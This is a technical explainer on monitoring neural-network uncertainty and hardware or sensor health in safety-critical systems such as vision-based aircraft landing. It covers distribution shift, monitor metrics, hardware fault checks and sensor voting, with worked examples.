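# On-board monitoring of machine learning uncertainty and system health in safety-critical machines

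## What an on-board monitor has to detect

An on-board monitor runs inside a machine and continuously checks, during operation, whether the machine can still rely on its own parts. Aircraft, cars, robots and medical devices have long checked their processors, sensors and mechanical parts. Such checks became harder to design once engineers began using neural networks for some jobs, above all interpreting camera images. A neural network's behaviour comes from training examples instead of rules an engineer wrote, and it can return a wrong answer even when all the equipment around it works perfectly.

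In vision-based landing, for example, a camera films the approach, a network locates the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation converts the runway's place in the image into the aircraft's position. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a small object detector to draw a box around the runway. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, built a network that marks the four runway corners instead. They explain that small errors matter because the runway may be less than ten pixels wide from several kilometres away, and a mistake of more than two pixels can move the computed position by hundreds of metres.

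The system can go wrong in at least four ways. A stray particle can flip a bit in the memory that holds the network's parameters, so that the computer runs a slightly different network from the one the engineers tested. Dirt on the lens can smear part of the picture. Fog can drift over the airfield when the training images showed only clear days. The network can also put the box in the wrong place when the image is sharp and the weather is fine. The detector of Dario and colleagues was wrong on about a fifth of its uncorrupted test images, though the standard of overlap was strict and some of the images were taken from outside the intended approach path.

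### From fault to failure

The network in this example is a learned component, a trained model that does one job inside a larger system. A monitor is a function that runs beside a component and determines whether the rest of the system may use the component's output. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) sorts monitors by whether they take their signal from the network's input, the values in its inner layers, or its output. After an alarm, the system needs a fallback, which is what it does instead of using the component's output. During a landing, the pilot might take over, or the aircraft might break off the approach and climb away.

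Dependability engineering, the older discipline that deals with faults in any kind of system, has a vocabulary for how trouble spreads. A fault is a cause, such as the flipped bit or a gap in the training data. An error is the wrong internal state that follows when something activates the fault: box coordinates forty pixels off, say. A failure occurs when the service that the system delivers departs from correct service, as when the autopilot steers for a point beside the runway. Neither step is inevitable. A damaged parameter that no image brings into play produces no error, and one bad box in a long run of good ones may vanish when the navigation software smooths the sequence. The chain also repeats from level to level, since the network's failure to locate the runway enters the navigation software as a fault. Monitors are there to break the chain before it reaches the aircraft's flight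 path. (Machine learning papers use "error" more loosely, for any wrong answer, and most of the literature on monitors does the same.)

### Why there is nothing to check the answer against

An ordinary network has no output that means "I don't know". A classifier computes one number $z_k$ for each class and converts these numbers into shares with the softmax function,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

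and the shares are positive and add up to one for any input whatever. A cat-or-dog classifier that receives a picture of a frog will divide the total between cat and dog. The corner-finding network of Valentin and colleagues has the same property in geometric form. It cuts the image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, gives each patch a softmax weight, and returns the weighted average of the patch centres. That average always exists. If a picture without a runway happened to give every patch equal weight, the network would place all four corners at the exact centre of the image. A box detector can at least return no box, but "no runway here" is an answer too, and sometimes a wrong one.

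Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, object to using the shares as a warning, because softmax only normalizes numbers into what look like probabilities and often yields overconfident predictions. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows a well-regarded image classifier mislabelling one test photograph as a typewriter keyboard with 83% certainty and another as a stone wall with 88%. Ideally, confidence would be calibrated, meaning that it matches the observed share of correct answers. Of all the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should then be right, but even perfect calibration would not show which answers are in the other 20%.

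*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines $\Omega(x)$ as the correct answer to an input $x$, given by an imaginary oracle. $\Omega(x)$ is known for images that people have labelled but not for an image the aircraft's camera has just taken, which is why the aircraft needs the network.

Some learned components avoid this difficulty. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that compress the tables of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The full table gives the right advisory (a turn, a climb, no action) for every encounter on a fixed grid of distances, angles and times. Engineers can therefore run the network on every grid point before flight and store the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. On board, the system checks this short list of corrections before using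 the network. In the best designs, the network represents at least 97% of the table's entries correctly.

Nobody can draw up such a table for camera images. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 separate values, but the larger obstacle is that no specification states which arrangements of pixels are a runway. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) notes that engineers turned to machine learning because they lacked such a specification. A laser scanner or a second camera can be used to check the network's output on geometry, but Ferreira and colleagues note that simple sensors cannot adequately check purely semantic questions, such as what kind of object is in view. A monitor therefore mostly has to work from indirect signs.

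### Two kinds of uncertainty, two kinds of shift

A model's uncertainty can be aleatoric, which comes from randomness or noise in the data, or epistemic, which comes from what the model has not learned. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. A person may give even odds on both, but a dictionary can settle only the second (it means head). On the approach, a runway nine pixels wide leaves the position of its edge slightly ambiguous however good the training was, so this uncertainty is aleatoric. If the network has trained only on green fields and is given an image of a runway in snow, its uncertainty is epistemic.

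Aleatoric uncertainty, which textbooks call irreducible, is irreducible only for a fixed set of measurements. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two overlapping classes that become fully separable once each example has a second feature. Similarly, an aircraft that flies closer to an object gets more pixels of it. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) also argues that reducibility depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), "epistemic" in machine learning usually means only uncertainty about the trained parameters, which more training data would reduce. The source of uncertainty matters when a monitor lets the system refuse an answer or wait for a better one, but it might not matter if the system had to act on every prediction.

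The inputs themselves can drift away from the training data in appearance or in content. In a covariate shift the same things look different. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define it as a change in the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, while $p(y \mid x)$, the distribution of labels for a given input, stays constant. Night-time images for a model trained by day are an example, and so are the dirty lens and the fog. (The definition is an idealization. Once fog hides the runway completely, it is no longer clear that the old label applies.)

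In a semantic shift, new things appear or the meaning of a label changes. Hodge and colleagues distinguish a label shift, in which $p(y)$ changes, for instance because a new class arrives, from a concept shift, in which $p(y \mid x)$ changes while $p(x)$ does not. Ferreira and colleagues instead call an object of an unknown class a "novelty" and keep "semantic shift" for known things in odd forms, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when the training pictures came from summer. Dario and colleagues put all of these under semantic shift, which is more convenient. The difference between semantic shift and degraded images matters in practice. Image processing or a backup camera may undo the effect of a dirty lens, but neither helps when a dog crosses the road in front of a street-scene model that has no class for dogs, because every answer available to the model is wrong.

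### Three regions that are easy to confuse

Talk of "unfamiliar conditions" runs together three different sets of inputs.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which the system is designed to work. Dario and colleagues write theirs out: clear daylight without fog or rain, one fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside a defined approach cone, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out and within 4 degrees to either side. The training distribution is the distribution from which the training data came, and an input from anywhere else is out-of-distribution (OOD). The model's scope is the set of inputs on which this particular model is right. In the notation of Guérin and colleagues, for a model $f$,

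$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}.$$

An input outside that set is out-of-model-scope (OMS), whether or not it is familiar. Retraining the network changes its scope, even when the data and the ODD stay the same. Valentin and colleagues instead use the term for an input in which the model fails to find enough task-relevant features.

The edges of some regions are harder to locate than others. Engineers write the ODD themselves and can test many of its conditions with simple rules. The edge of the training distribution is vague. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, but there was no clear step at which the photographs became OOD. The scope is sharply defined, but locating its edge requires $\Omega$, which is available only for labelled data.

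The operational design domain (ODD), the training data and what the model has learned do not automatically cover the same inputs. Only about 64% of the 12,212 training images in the runway dataset fell inside the ODD that Dario and colleagues had stated, and they discarded the rest before training. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the gaps with a traffic-sign reader for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside its ODD. A rare European sign that occurs in only a handful of training images is inside the ODD, but the data barely cover it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that the data do cover.

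Of the four runway cases, fog is outside the ODD, but a monitor that checks only position and attitude cannot detect it, so the monitor must also check the image. With a dirty lens, the aircraft may satisfy every stated condition about place and weather while the image is unlike anything in the training set. The clear image that the network misinterprets is inside the ODD and the training distribution but outside the model's scope. The flipped bit doesn't fit any of these categories. The image is good, but the computer is no longer running $f$, and checking inputs cannot detect that.

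### How to score a monitor

Most monitors compute a score for each input and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The monitor can reject a wrong output, accept a wrong one (a missed failure), reject a correct one (a false alarm), or accept a correct one. The example below uses ten invented inputs and a threshold of 0.5.

| Input | Like the training data? | Network's output | Score | Outcome |
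|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear, close to the runway | yes | correct | 0.05 | correct, accepted |
| 2. Clear, far away | yes | correct | 0.10 | correct, accepted |
| 3. Clear, ordinary runway | yes | wrong | 0.15 | missed failure |
| 4. Clear, aircraft banking | yes | correct | 0.20 | correct, accepted |
| 5. Clear, lake beside runway | yes | correct | 0.30 | correct, accepted |
| 6. Clear, pale concrete | yes | correct | 0.40 | correct, accepted |
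| 7. Snow beside runway | no | correct | 0.60 | false alarm |
| 8. Glare from low sun | no | correct | 0.65 | false alarm |
| 9. Dirt on the lens | no | wrong | 0.70 | wrong, rejected |
| 10. Fog | no | wrong | 0.90 | wrong, rejected |

The most common summary is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table has 3 wrong outputs and 7 correct ones, which make 21 pairs. Fog and dirt score higher than all seven correct outputs, and input 3 scores higher than only two, so the AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76. AUROC depends on what counts as a positive. If the task were to spot unfamiliar inputs instead of wrong outputs, the same scores would give an AUROC of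 1, because the four unfamiliar images have the four highest scores.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a designer has to pick one. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is more concrete. It is the share of correct outputs the monitor rejects when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the wrong ones. With only three wrong outputs, the monitor has to catch all three. This requires lowering the threshold to 0.15, which also rejects five of the seven correct outputs, a false-alarm rate of 71%. Ferreira and colleagues list the reverse measure, the detection rate when the monitor accepts 95% of valid inputs, and the two are easy to confuse.

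Guerin and colleagues proposed three measures of what the whole system gains, which neither of these numbers shows. Dario and colleagues use a simplified form in which each measure is a share of all inputs. Safety gain is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor rejects (0.2 in the table), residual hazard is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor accepts (0.1), and availability cost is the share that the model gets right but the monitor rejects (0.2). Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's error rate without a monitor, here 0.3. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would bring the residual hazard to zero but raise the availability cost to 0.5, leaving the aircraft with two usable images out of ten.

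The original definitions are more general. They use a safety return $R^S$ and a mission return $R^M$, which add up how safe the system stays and how much of its task it completes after a prediction. With $m$ for the monitor, $f^*$ for a perfect model and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the ODD,

$$SG = \mathbb{E}[R^S_{(f,m)} - R^S_f], \quad RH = \mathbb{E}[R^S_{f^*} - R^S_{(f,m)}], \quad AC = \mathbb{E}[R^M_f - R^M_{(f,m)}].$$

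This version can count a missed pedestrian on the road as worse than one on the pavement. It also allows a negative safety gain, which simple counting cannot show. For example, a car that brakes hard on a motorway because of a false alarm may be less safe than a car with no monitor. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the three measures to a driving system. All of these figures come from labelled test sets, because only labelled data shows which outputs were wrong, and they apply to operation only as far as the test set resembles it. Guerin and colleagues add that the figures hold for one model in one domain, and that the same monitoring method may not do as well on another.

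### Five views on what to watch

Reliability engineers tend to start with health monitoring, the continuous checking of hardware, sensors and software for faults and wear. Researchers in Bayesian and statistical machine learning prefer to have the model estimate its own uncertainty. OOD-detection researchers, many of them in computer vision, compare inputs with the training data to reject unfamiliar samples "rather than make overconfident predictions", in the words of *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024). Guérin and colleagues, and some roboticists, look for signs that the particular model in use is about to make an error. Control engineers often leave the model alone and limit the system's actions through run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified component overrides a complex one before the system breaks a safety limit. Many designs combine several of these approaches, and Schotschneider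 and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers every risk. The disagreements concern four questions: whether unfamiliar inputs are the ones that cause errors, what error rates a monitor can guarantee, what the machine should do after an alarm, and whether a monitor can count as evidence of safety.

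## Finding faults in the computer and its software

Reliability engineers start with the computer because they can count its faults. They separate systematic faults, which come from mistakes in design or manufacture, from random faults, which occur because every electronic part eventually fails. The chip maker Texas Instruments (2020) gives a car designed with square wheels as an example of a systematic fault. Careful development can remove systematic faults, but it cannot stop a transistor from wearing out or a cosmic ray from striking one, so the machine has to detect random faults while it runs.

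The list of random hardware faults to check for is fairly short. According to *HCCA-SAFE*, a study of fault injection in automotive chips, ISO 26262 (the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles) models them as either permanent, such as a wire stuck at 0 or 1, or transient, such as a bit flipped by radiation or by interference between signals. Engineers can cause these faults on purpose and count how many a check catches. There is no comparable list of the ways a camera image can mislead a neural network.

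Engineers usually measure failure rates in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours of operation. Texas Instruments (2021) estimates a total of 19.31 FIT for one automotive network chip: 8.13 from permanent faults in the silicon, 1.20 from transient faults and 9.98 from the package around the silicon. The two standards that engineers commonly use to calculate these estimates give different results for the package.

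### The standard checks

A watchdog timer detects a program that has stopped. The timer counts down, and the program has to restart it at regular intervals. If the program hangs, the count reaches zero and the watchdog resets the processor. A simple watchdog misses a program that is stuck in a loop containing the restart command. A windowed watchdog also reacts when the restart comes too early, and a question-and-answer watchdog sends a number from which the program must compute the right reply. In the safety manual for its Hercules microcontrollers, Texas Instruments recommends these more elaborate types, preferably on a separate chip, where one fault is less likely to disable both the processor and its watchdog.

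Software can also finish its work late or in the wrong order. AUTOSAR is a partnership of car makers and suppliers that standardizes vehicle software, and its *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2020) includes a check for each of these faults. Deadline supervision measures the time between two points in a program, and logical supervision checks that the program passes its checkpoints in a permitted order. In the landing system, deadline supervision would detect that the network is taking 200 milliseconds per image instead of 30. Logical supervision would detect a position calculation that runs before the network has produced a new box.

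Lockstep processors check whether the computer's arithmetic is right. Two identical cores run the same program on the same data, and a comparator triggers an error signal or a reset if their results differ. A mismatch doesn't show which core is wrong. With a third core, the two that agree can outvote a faulty one (triple modular redundancy), but this needs about three times the hardware of a single core. In *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) consider that too expensive for many robots and cars.

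Memory needs its own protection, because two cores that read the same damaged word will produce the same wrong result. Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each word. Each check bit makes the number of ones even within a chosen group of bits, and the groups overlap so that every bit belongs to a different combination of them. When one bit flips, the hardware locates it from the groups whose count has become odd and flips it back. The usual design adds one more check bit, so that it can correct any single flip in a word and detect any two. Some systems also "scrub" the memory by reading each word in turn, correcting any single flip and writing the word back before a second flip occurs in it.

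A trained network's weights stay constant during operation, so a checksum can detect changes in them too. Before release, engineers compute a short number from all the weights, for example the 32-bit remainder in a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). The computer recalculates this number at intervals and reloads the weights from a clean copy if the two numbers differ. A CRC catches every single-bit change, but only at the next scan, and the network may have processed many images by then. It also cannot check the values computed inside the network's layers, because they change with every image and so have no fixed reference number.

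Periodic self-tests look for permanent faults by feeding known patterns through a circuit and comparing the responses with stored ones. They also test the other checks, such as the lockstep comparator. If the comparator is stuck on "equal", the aircraft flies normally and nobody notices the fault until a core also fails. ISO 26262 calls this a latent fault. The Hercules manual allows tests for latent faults at start-up, at shutdown or periodically, because they do not have to finish within the short time the system has to react to a dangerous fault.

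Data can also be intact but out of date. If an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second uses an image that is half a second old, it computes the position it had 35 metres earlier. If software keeps delivering the same stored image, the network will keep finding the runway in it correctly. AUTOSAR's *E2E Protocol Specification* (2024) protects messages with a counter, an identifier, a length field, a CRC and a timeout. A repeated counter value reveals an old message, a gap reveals a lost one, and the timeout detects when messages stop arriving. AUTOSAR's *Requirements on E2E* (2020) describes the purpose as safe transmission over a path that is not itself safety-related. For camera images, the counter must be added as close to the camera as possible, because a buffer that adds it further along will give old images new counter values.

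### Counting what the checks catch

Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous hardware failure rate that the built-in checks detect:

$$DC = \frac{\lambda_{\text{detected}}}{\lambda_{\text{dangerous}}}.$$

Suppose a controller has 100 dangerous failures per billion hours (100 FIT). The checks would miss one of these failures at 99% coverage and ten at 90%. A million cars that each drive 300 hours a year accumulate 0.3 billion hours, so their controllers would have 30 dangerous failures a year. With 99% coverage, one such failure would go undetected about every three years.

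ISO 26262 sets its targets by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D for the most serious hazards. The single-point fault metric is the share of the failure rate that remains after subtracting faults that no check covers and faults that slip past their check. *ACCESS* (2024) gives it as

$$SPFM = 1 - \frac{\lambda_{SPF} + \lambda_{RF}}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda_{SPF}$ is the rate of uncovered (single-point) faults, $\lambda_{RF}$ the rate of residual faults that escape, and $\lambda$ the total. The latent fault metric does the same for faults that stay hidden until a second one arrives. Finally, the standard caps the rate at which random hardware failures may violate a safety goal. Texas Instruments lists these values:

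| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | Maximum failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | at least 90% | at least 60% | 100 FIT |
| ASIL C | at least 97% | at least 80% | 100 FIT |
| ASIL D | at least 99% | at least 90% | 10 FIT |

Designers treat the failure rates in the last column as budgets for a whole system's hardware. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a control unit rated at 3 FIT, which in an ASIL D system leaves 7 FIT for all the other hardware. Diagnostics reduce the network chip's failure rate from 19.31 FIT to 3.67 FIT, and its single-point metric is 80.75%. That metric is below the ASIL B target, but the targets apply to a whole system, in which a check elsewhere may catch faults that the chip's own checks miss. The chip's diagnostic coverage is lowest for transient faults, at 50%.

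No other kind of monitor comes with accounts this detailed, and engineers have good reason to value them. But the accounts are only as good as the list of failure modes they are based on. Fault tree analysis, one of the standard methods, assumes that failures are independent, which is not always true, according to slides from the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre. Two lockstep cores that share a power supply, for example, can fail together.

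### What a flipped bit does to a network

Many networks store numbers in a 32-bit format with one sign bit $s$, eight exponent bits that form an integer $e$, and 23 bits for a fraction $f$ between 0 and 1. For ordinary values,

$$v = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times (1+f).$$

The number 0.5 has $s=0$, $e=126$ (01111110 in binary) and $f=0$. What a flip does to it depends almost entirely on where it lands.

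| Bit of 0.5 that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about $2.7 \times 10^{-20}$ |
| Highest exponent bit | about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ |

In the last row, the flip raises the exponent by 128, from 126 to 254, which gives $2^{127}$. The same flip shrinks a weight of 3.0 to practically zero, because its highest exponent bit is already 1. *TreeFI* (2026) presents a testing method that uses this dependence on the original value. Flipping every bit of every number for every input is impractical in a modern network, so the method groups values into ranges that behave alike under a flip and samples from each range.

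Most bit flips do no harm. A change in the eighth decimal place has a negligible effect on a sum of thousands of terms. Many networks set negative values to zero, which removes some errors, and a classifier's answer changes only if a different class ends up with the highest score. Chen and colleagues add that the common operations in a network are monotone, so a larger deviation at the start tends to remain larger at the output. The dangerous flips are therefore mostly in the high-order bits. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cites earlier work in which single flips in the most significant bits of the weights made a network's output nearly random.

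A bit flip cannot turn an 8-bit integer into a number as large as $10^{38}$, but it can still cause large errors in hardware that uses 8-bit integers. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) simulates accelerators that use 8 bits for inputs and weights but 32 bits for running sums, so a flip in a sum can cause a very large error before the hardware converts the result back to 8 bits.

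A silent data corruption is a wrong result that, unlike a crash, comes without any error signal. *Towards an extensive set of criteria for safety and cyber-security evaluation* describes it as the most severe failure mode in practice because users go on trusting the output. Chen and colleagues measured how often single bit flips cause it in six image classifiers and two networks that steer a car. They chose ten inputs that each network handled correctly, then did 3,000 or 5,000 runs per network, flipping one random bit in the output of a random operation in each run. On average, 14.92% of the flips changed a classifier's answer. In one steering example, a flip changed the commanded angle from 156.58 degrees to −46.47 degrees.

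Their remedy, Ranger, is a form of range restriction. Before release, it runs about a fifth of the training data through the network and records the smallest and largest value, $l$ and $u$, at each activation layer. During operation it replaces every activation $a$ with

$$a' = \min(\max(a, l),\, u).$$

Ranger clips the values at a network's activation layers to set limits, so a faulty value of $10^{38}$ becomes, say, 10, which is still wrong but small enough for the rest of the network to tolerate. The limits also have to cover some of the operations between activation layers. In the paper's example, a fault turns a 2 into 1,026 just after a layer with a limit of 10, and the next layer has a limit of 1,000. If Ranger clipped only at the activation layers, the next layer would reduce the faulty value only to 1,000, which would then spread through the network. Ranger therefore applies the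 limit of 10 to the operation in between as well, which reduces the value to 10.

Ranger cut silent corruptions in the classifiers from 14.92% of bit flips to 0.44%, with 0.53% more computation on average and no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. In a steering model from Comma.ai, the rate fell from 24.98% to 0.49%. In Nvidia's Dave model, it fell only from 20.42% to 7.35%, because that network converts its result to an angle in radians with a function that amplifies small deviations.

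These percentages measure the effects of flips that have already occurred, not how often flips occur. The experiments also assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory, so they covered only faults in the processor's calculations, which last for a single image. A flip in a stored weight affects every image until the weights are reloaded. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, searched the weights of a production driver-assistance system for the bits that distort its driving most and the moments when a flip would do most damage. They found 29.56 times as many hazardous faults as the best competing search. Cosmic rays strike bits at random, so this figure measures the quality of the search rather than the likelihood of a hazardous flip, but it shows that random sampling can badly underestimate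 the number of dangerous bits.

### Accelerators under radiation

*Safe-NEureka* (2026) cites a rate of about $4.66 \times 10^{-9}$ bit flips per bit per day for one commercial memory in geostationary orbit. At that rate, a small image classifier with 568,474 stored 16-bit constants, or about 9.1 million bits, would have one flip roughly every 24 days. In chips built to run networks fast, one fault in a shared unit such as a scheduler can also affect many processing elements at once.

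Many of these accelerators run on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose wiring is set by a configuration memory. A bit flip in that memory can change the circuit. *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) found little consideration of radiation in most published designs. The exceptions combined triple redundancy with scrubbing of the configuration memory and were tested in a particle beam.

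*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most detailed recent tests, in which a classifier of the size just described ran in a proton beam on a commercial FPGA board without special protection. The classifier processed the same ten images repeatedly, in blocks of 100. The work stopped completely seven times, and recovery required anything from restarting a program to cycling the power. A watchdog would detect such stops.

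It would not have noticed the failure in a block of 100 images near the end. The first 61 answers were right, but the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten test images showed a bird. Answers still arrived every 23 to 24 milliseconds and the program kept running. The operating system logged no related error, and the sampled supply power was normal. A memory test had passed just before the block, but it covered only 0.5% of the memory. The wrong answers stopped only because the test procedure reloaded the accelerator after every 100 images, and the next block failed to complete.

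Engineers turn such counts into a cross section, the number of events $N$ divided by the number of particles per square centimetre $\Phi$, and multiply it by the particle flux expected in service to estimate a failure rate. For wrong outputs under the wider of two beams, Memon and colleagues got $\sigma = N/\Phi = 1.6 \times 10^{-10}$ cm², but from only two events, and the upper end of the 95% interval is about thirty times the lower. They also lost the answers from 30 of the 92 blocks. All the failures occurred under the wider beam, which also struck a memory chip without error correction. The memory may have caused the failures, but the beam width changed together with the order of the runs and the accumulated dose, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) explains that a beam test is more realistic than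 injecting faults in simulation, but a simulation lets engineers follow a fault through the circuit.

Memon and colleagues conclude that such systems need checks on the content of the answers and a recovery procedure that resets any part that can stay corrupted. The computer can check content during operation by occasionally processing a stored test image and comparing the result with the known answer. A single test image would have exposed the 39 birds, but it would not reliably catch a damaged weight that matters only for other images, so the checksum on the weights is still necessary.

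### When the computer is healthy and the model is wrong

None of these checks can detect an error the network has learned when the computer is working correctly. If the network misplaces the runway in a clear image, both lockstep cores compute the same wrong box, the weights match their checksum and the box arrives on time. The fault is systematic because the same image will produce the same wrong box on every aircraft in the fleet. Texas Instruments notes that ISO 26262 leaves systematic failures out of its hardware metrics. The Volpe Center states in its slides that software has no failure rate and that a system can be unsafe when none of its components has failed.

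The car industry treats errors that occur without a hardware or software fault as a separate problem, called the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* describes SOTIF as a complement to ISO 26262 that covers the limits of sensors and perception algorithms working as designed. The runway detector of Dario and colleagues would still have produced every wrong bounding box on a computer with perfect diagnostic coverage.

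## Finding faults in sensors and machinery

A processor that works correctly will still compute a wrong position from a bad measurement. Engineers who work on diagnosis (finding which part has failed) and prognostics (estimating when a part will fail) therefore also check the sensors and moving parts around the computer. Their checks use the physical limits on what a healthy machine can do. For example, an aircraft cannot jump forty metres sideways between two images, and two thermometers on the same pipe should agree. Engineers can write these checks without knowing how the network works, and the checks stay valid when the network is retrained.

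### Voting among redundant sensors

Two sensors that measure the same quantity can show that one of them is wrong, but not which one. A third usually settles the matter. Bozzano, Fall and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller*, gave a simulated airliner autopilot three copies of each sensor and a voter that passes a single value to the controller. For readings $s_1, s_2, s_3$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the voter's output is

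$$\hat{m} = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{2}(s_j + s_k) & \text{if exactly one pair } (j,k) \text{ agrees within } \varepsilon, \\ \frac{1}{3}(s_1+s_2+s_3) & \text{if all three agree or all three disagree.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose three vanes measure an aircraft's angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, as 5.0°, 5.4° and 26°. With a tolerance of 1°, only the first two agree, so the controller receives their average, 5.2°. If the readings were 5°, 12° and 26°, no two would agree, and the controller would receive the average of all three, 14.3°, which none of the vanes measured. The formula doesn't cover readings such as 5.0°, 5.8° and 6.6°, which contain two agreeing pairs. A voter that always takes the middle reading avoids this gap.

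In the simulations, a single vertical-speed sensor whose reading drifted down by only 0.0025 metres per second every second made the autopilot miss two of its four performance requirements. With three copies of each sensor, the autopilot met all four requirements even when one sensor in each group drifted.

Voting fails when two sensors go wrong together. If two of three sensors drift at the same rate, their readings match and the formula discards the good one. Something similar happened to a Lufthansa Airbus A321 in November 2014, when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at nearly the same angle after take-off from Bilbao. The flight computers rejected the working sensor and pushed the nose down, but the crew recovered control. *Distributed Fault-Tolerant Avionic Systems* (2010) describes how a four-channel system shuts down a faulty channel and continues with three, then with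 two, at which point a majority can no longer settle a disagreement. A fourth channel helps mainly against faults that arrive one at a time, since ice that blocks two sensors could as easily block three.

### Comparing a measurement with a prediction

A computer can also calculate what a sensor should read from measurements of other quantities. With the wings level and the air still, the angle of attack equals the aircraft's pitch angle minus its angle of climb. If the nose points 15° up and the aircraft climbs at 10°, the angle of attack is 5°. If the angle-of-attack vane reads 26°, the residual (the difference between the measured and predicted values) is 21°.

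*Robust Air Data Sensor Fault Diagnosis With Enhanced Fault Sensitivity* (2016) applies this idea to several simultaneous faults in angle-of-attack and airspeed sensors, which voting among three sensors cannot handle. The prediction uses no other air-data sensors, because whatever disabled one may have disabled them all. *Implementation of real-time moving horizon estimation* (2016) describes benchmark cases in which two of three sensors jam, oscillate or acquire a bias at the same time. Wind makes such faults harder to diagnose, because an updraught of 5 metres per second changes the angle of attack of an aircraft flying at 75 metres per second by almost 4°. A filter that is made too insensitive to wind also stops responding to the fault, and raising the detection threshold hides small faults.

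The usual way to set the threshold starts from a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the machine's state and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. In the notation of *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), a measurement $y$ and a predicted state $\hat{x}^-$ give

$$\tilde{y} = y - C\hat{x}^-, \qquad S = CP^-C^\top + R, \qquad d = \tilde{y}^\top S^{-1}\tilde{y}.$$

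$C$ converts the state into the measurement it should produce, $P^-$ is the uncertainty of the prediction, and $R$ is the sensor's noise. The covariance $S$ therefore describes how large a residual $\tilde{y}$ prediction uncertainty and sensor noise can produce, and $d$ measures the residual's size relative to $S$. If the model is right and the noise is Gaussian, $d$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each dimension of the measurement. For a two-dimensional measurement, the chance that $d$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ is $e^{-\tau/2}$, so a false-alarm rate of 1% requires $\tau = -2\ln 0.01 = 9.21$.

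In the landing system, suppose that the camera's network and a satellite-navigation receiver both report the aircraft's sideways and vertical position, and that inertial sensors supply the prediction. For both reports, the residual normally has a standard deviation of 4 metres sideways and 2 metres vertically, without correlation. The camera's position now differs from the prediction by 10 metres sideways and 5 metres vertically, and the receiver's by 2 metres and 1 metre:

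$$d_{\text{camera}} = \frac{10^2}{4^2} + \frac{5^2}{2^2} = 12.5, \qquad d_{\text{receiver}} = \frac{2^2}{4^2} + \frac{1^2}{2^2} = 0.5.$$

The camera fails the test and the receiver passes. The pattern of results isolates the fault:

| Camera | Receiver | Likely source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | the camera, or the network that interprets its images |
| passes | fails | the receiver |
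| fails | fails | the inertial prediction, or both sensors |

The test cannot distinguish a broken camera from an error by the neural network. This is largely an advantage for a safety engineer, because the same calculation can catch a misplaced runway box even when the image is clear. Like other geometric checks, the test cannot identify the kind of object in view.

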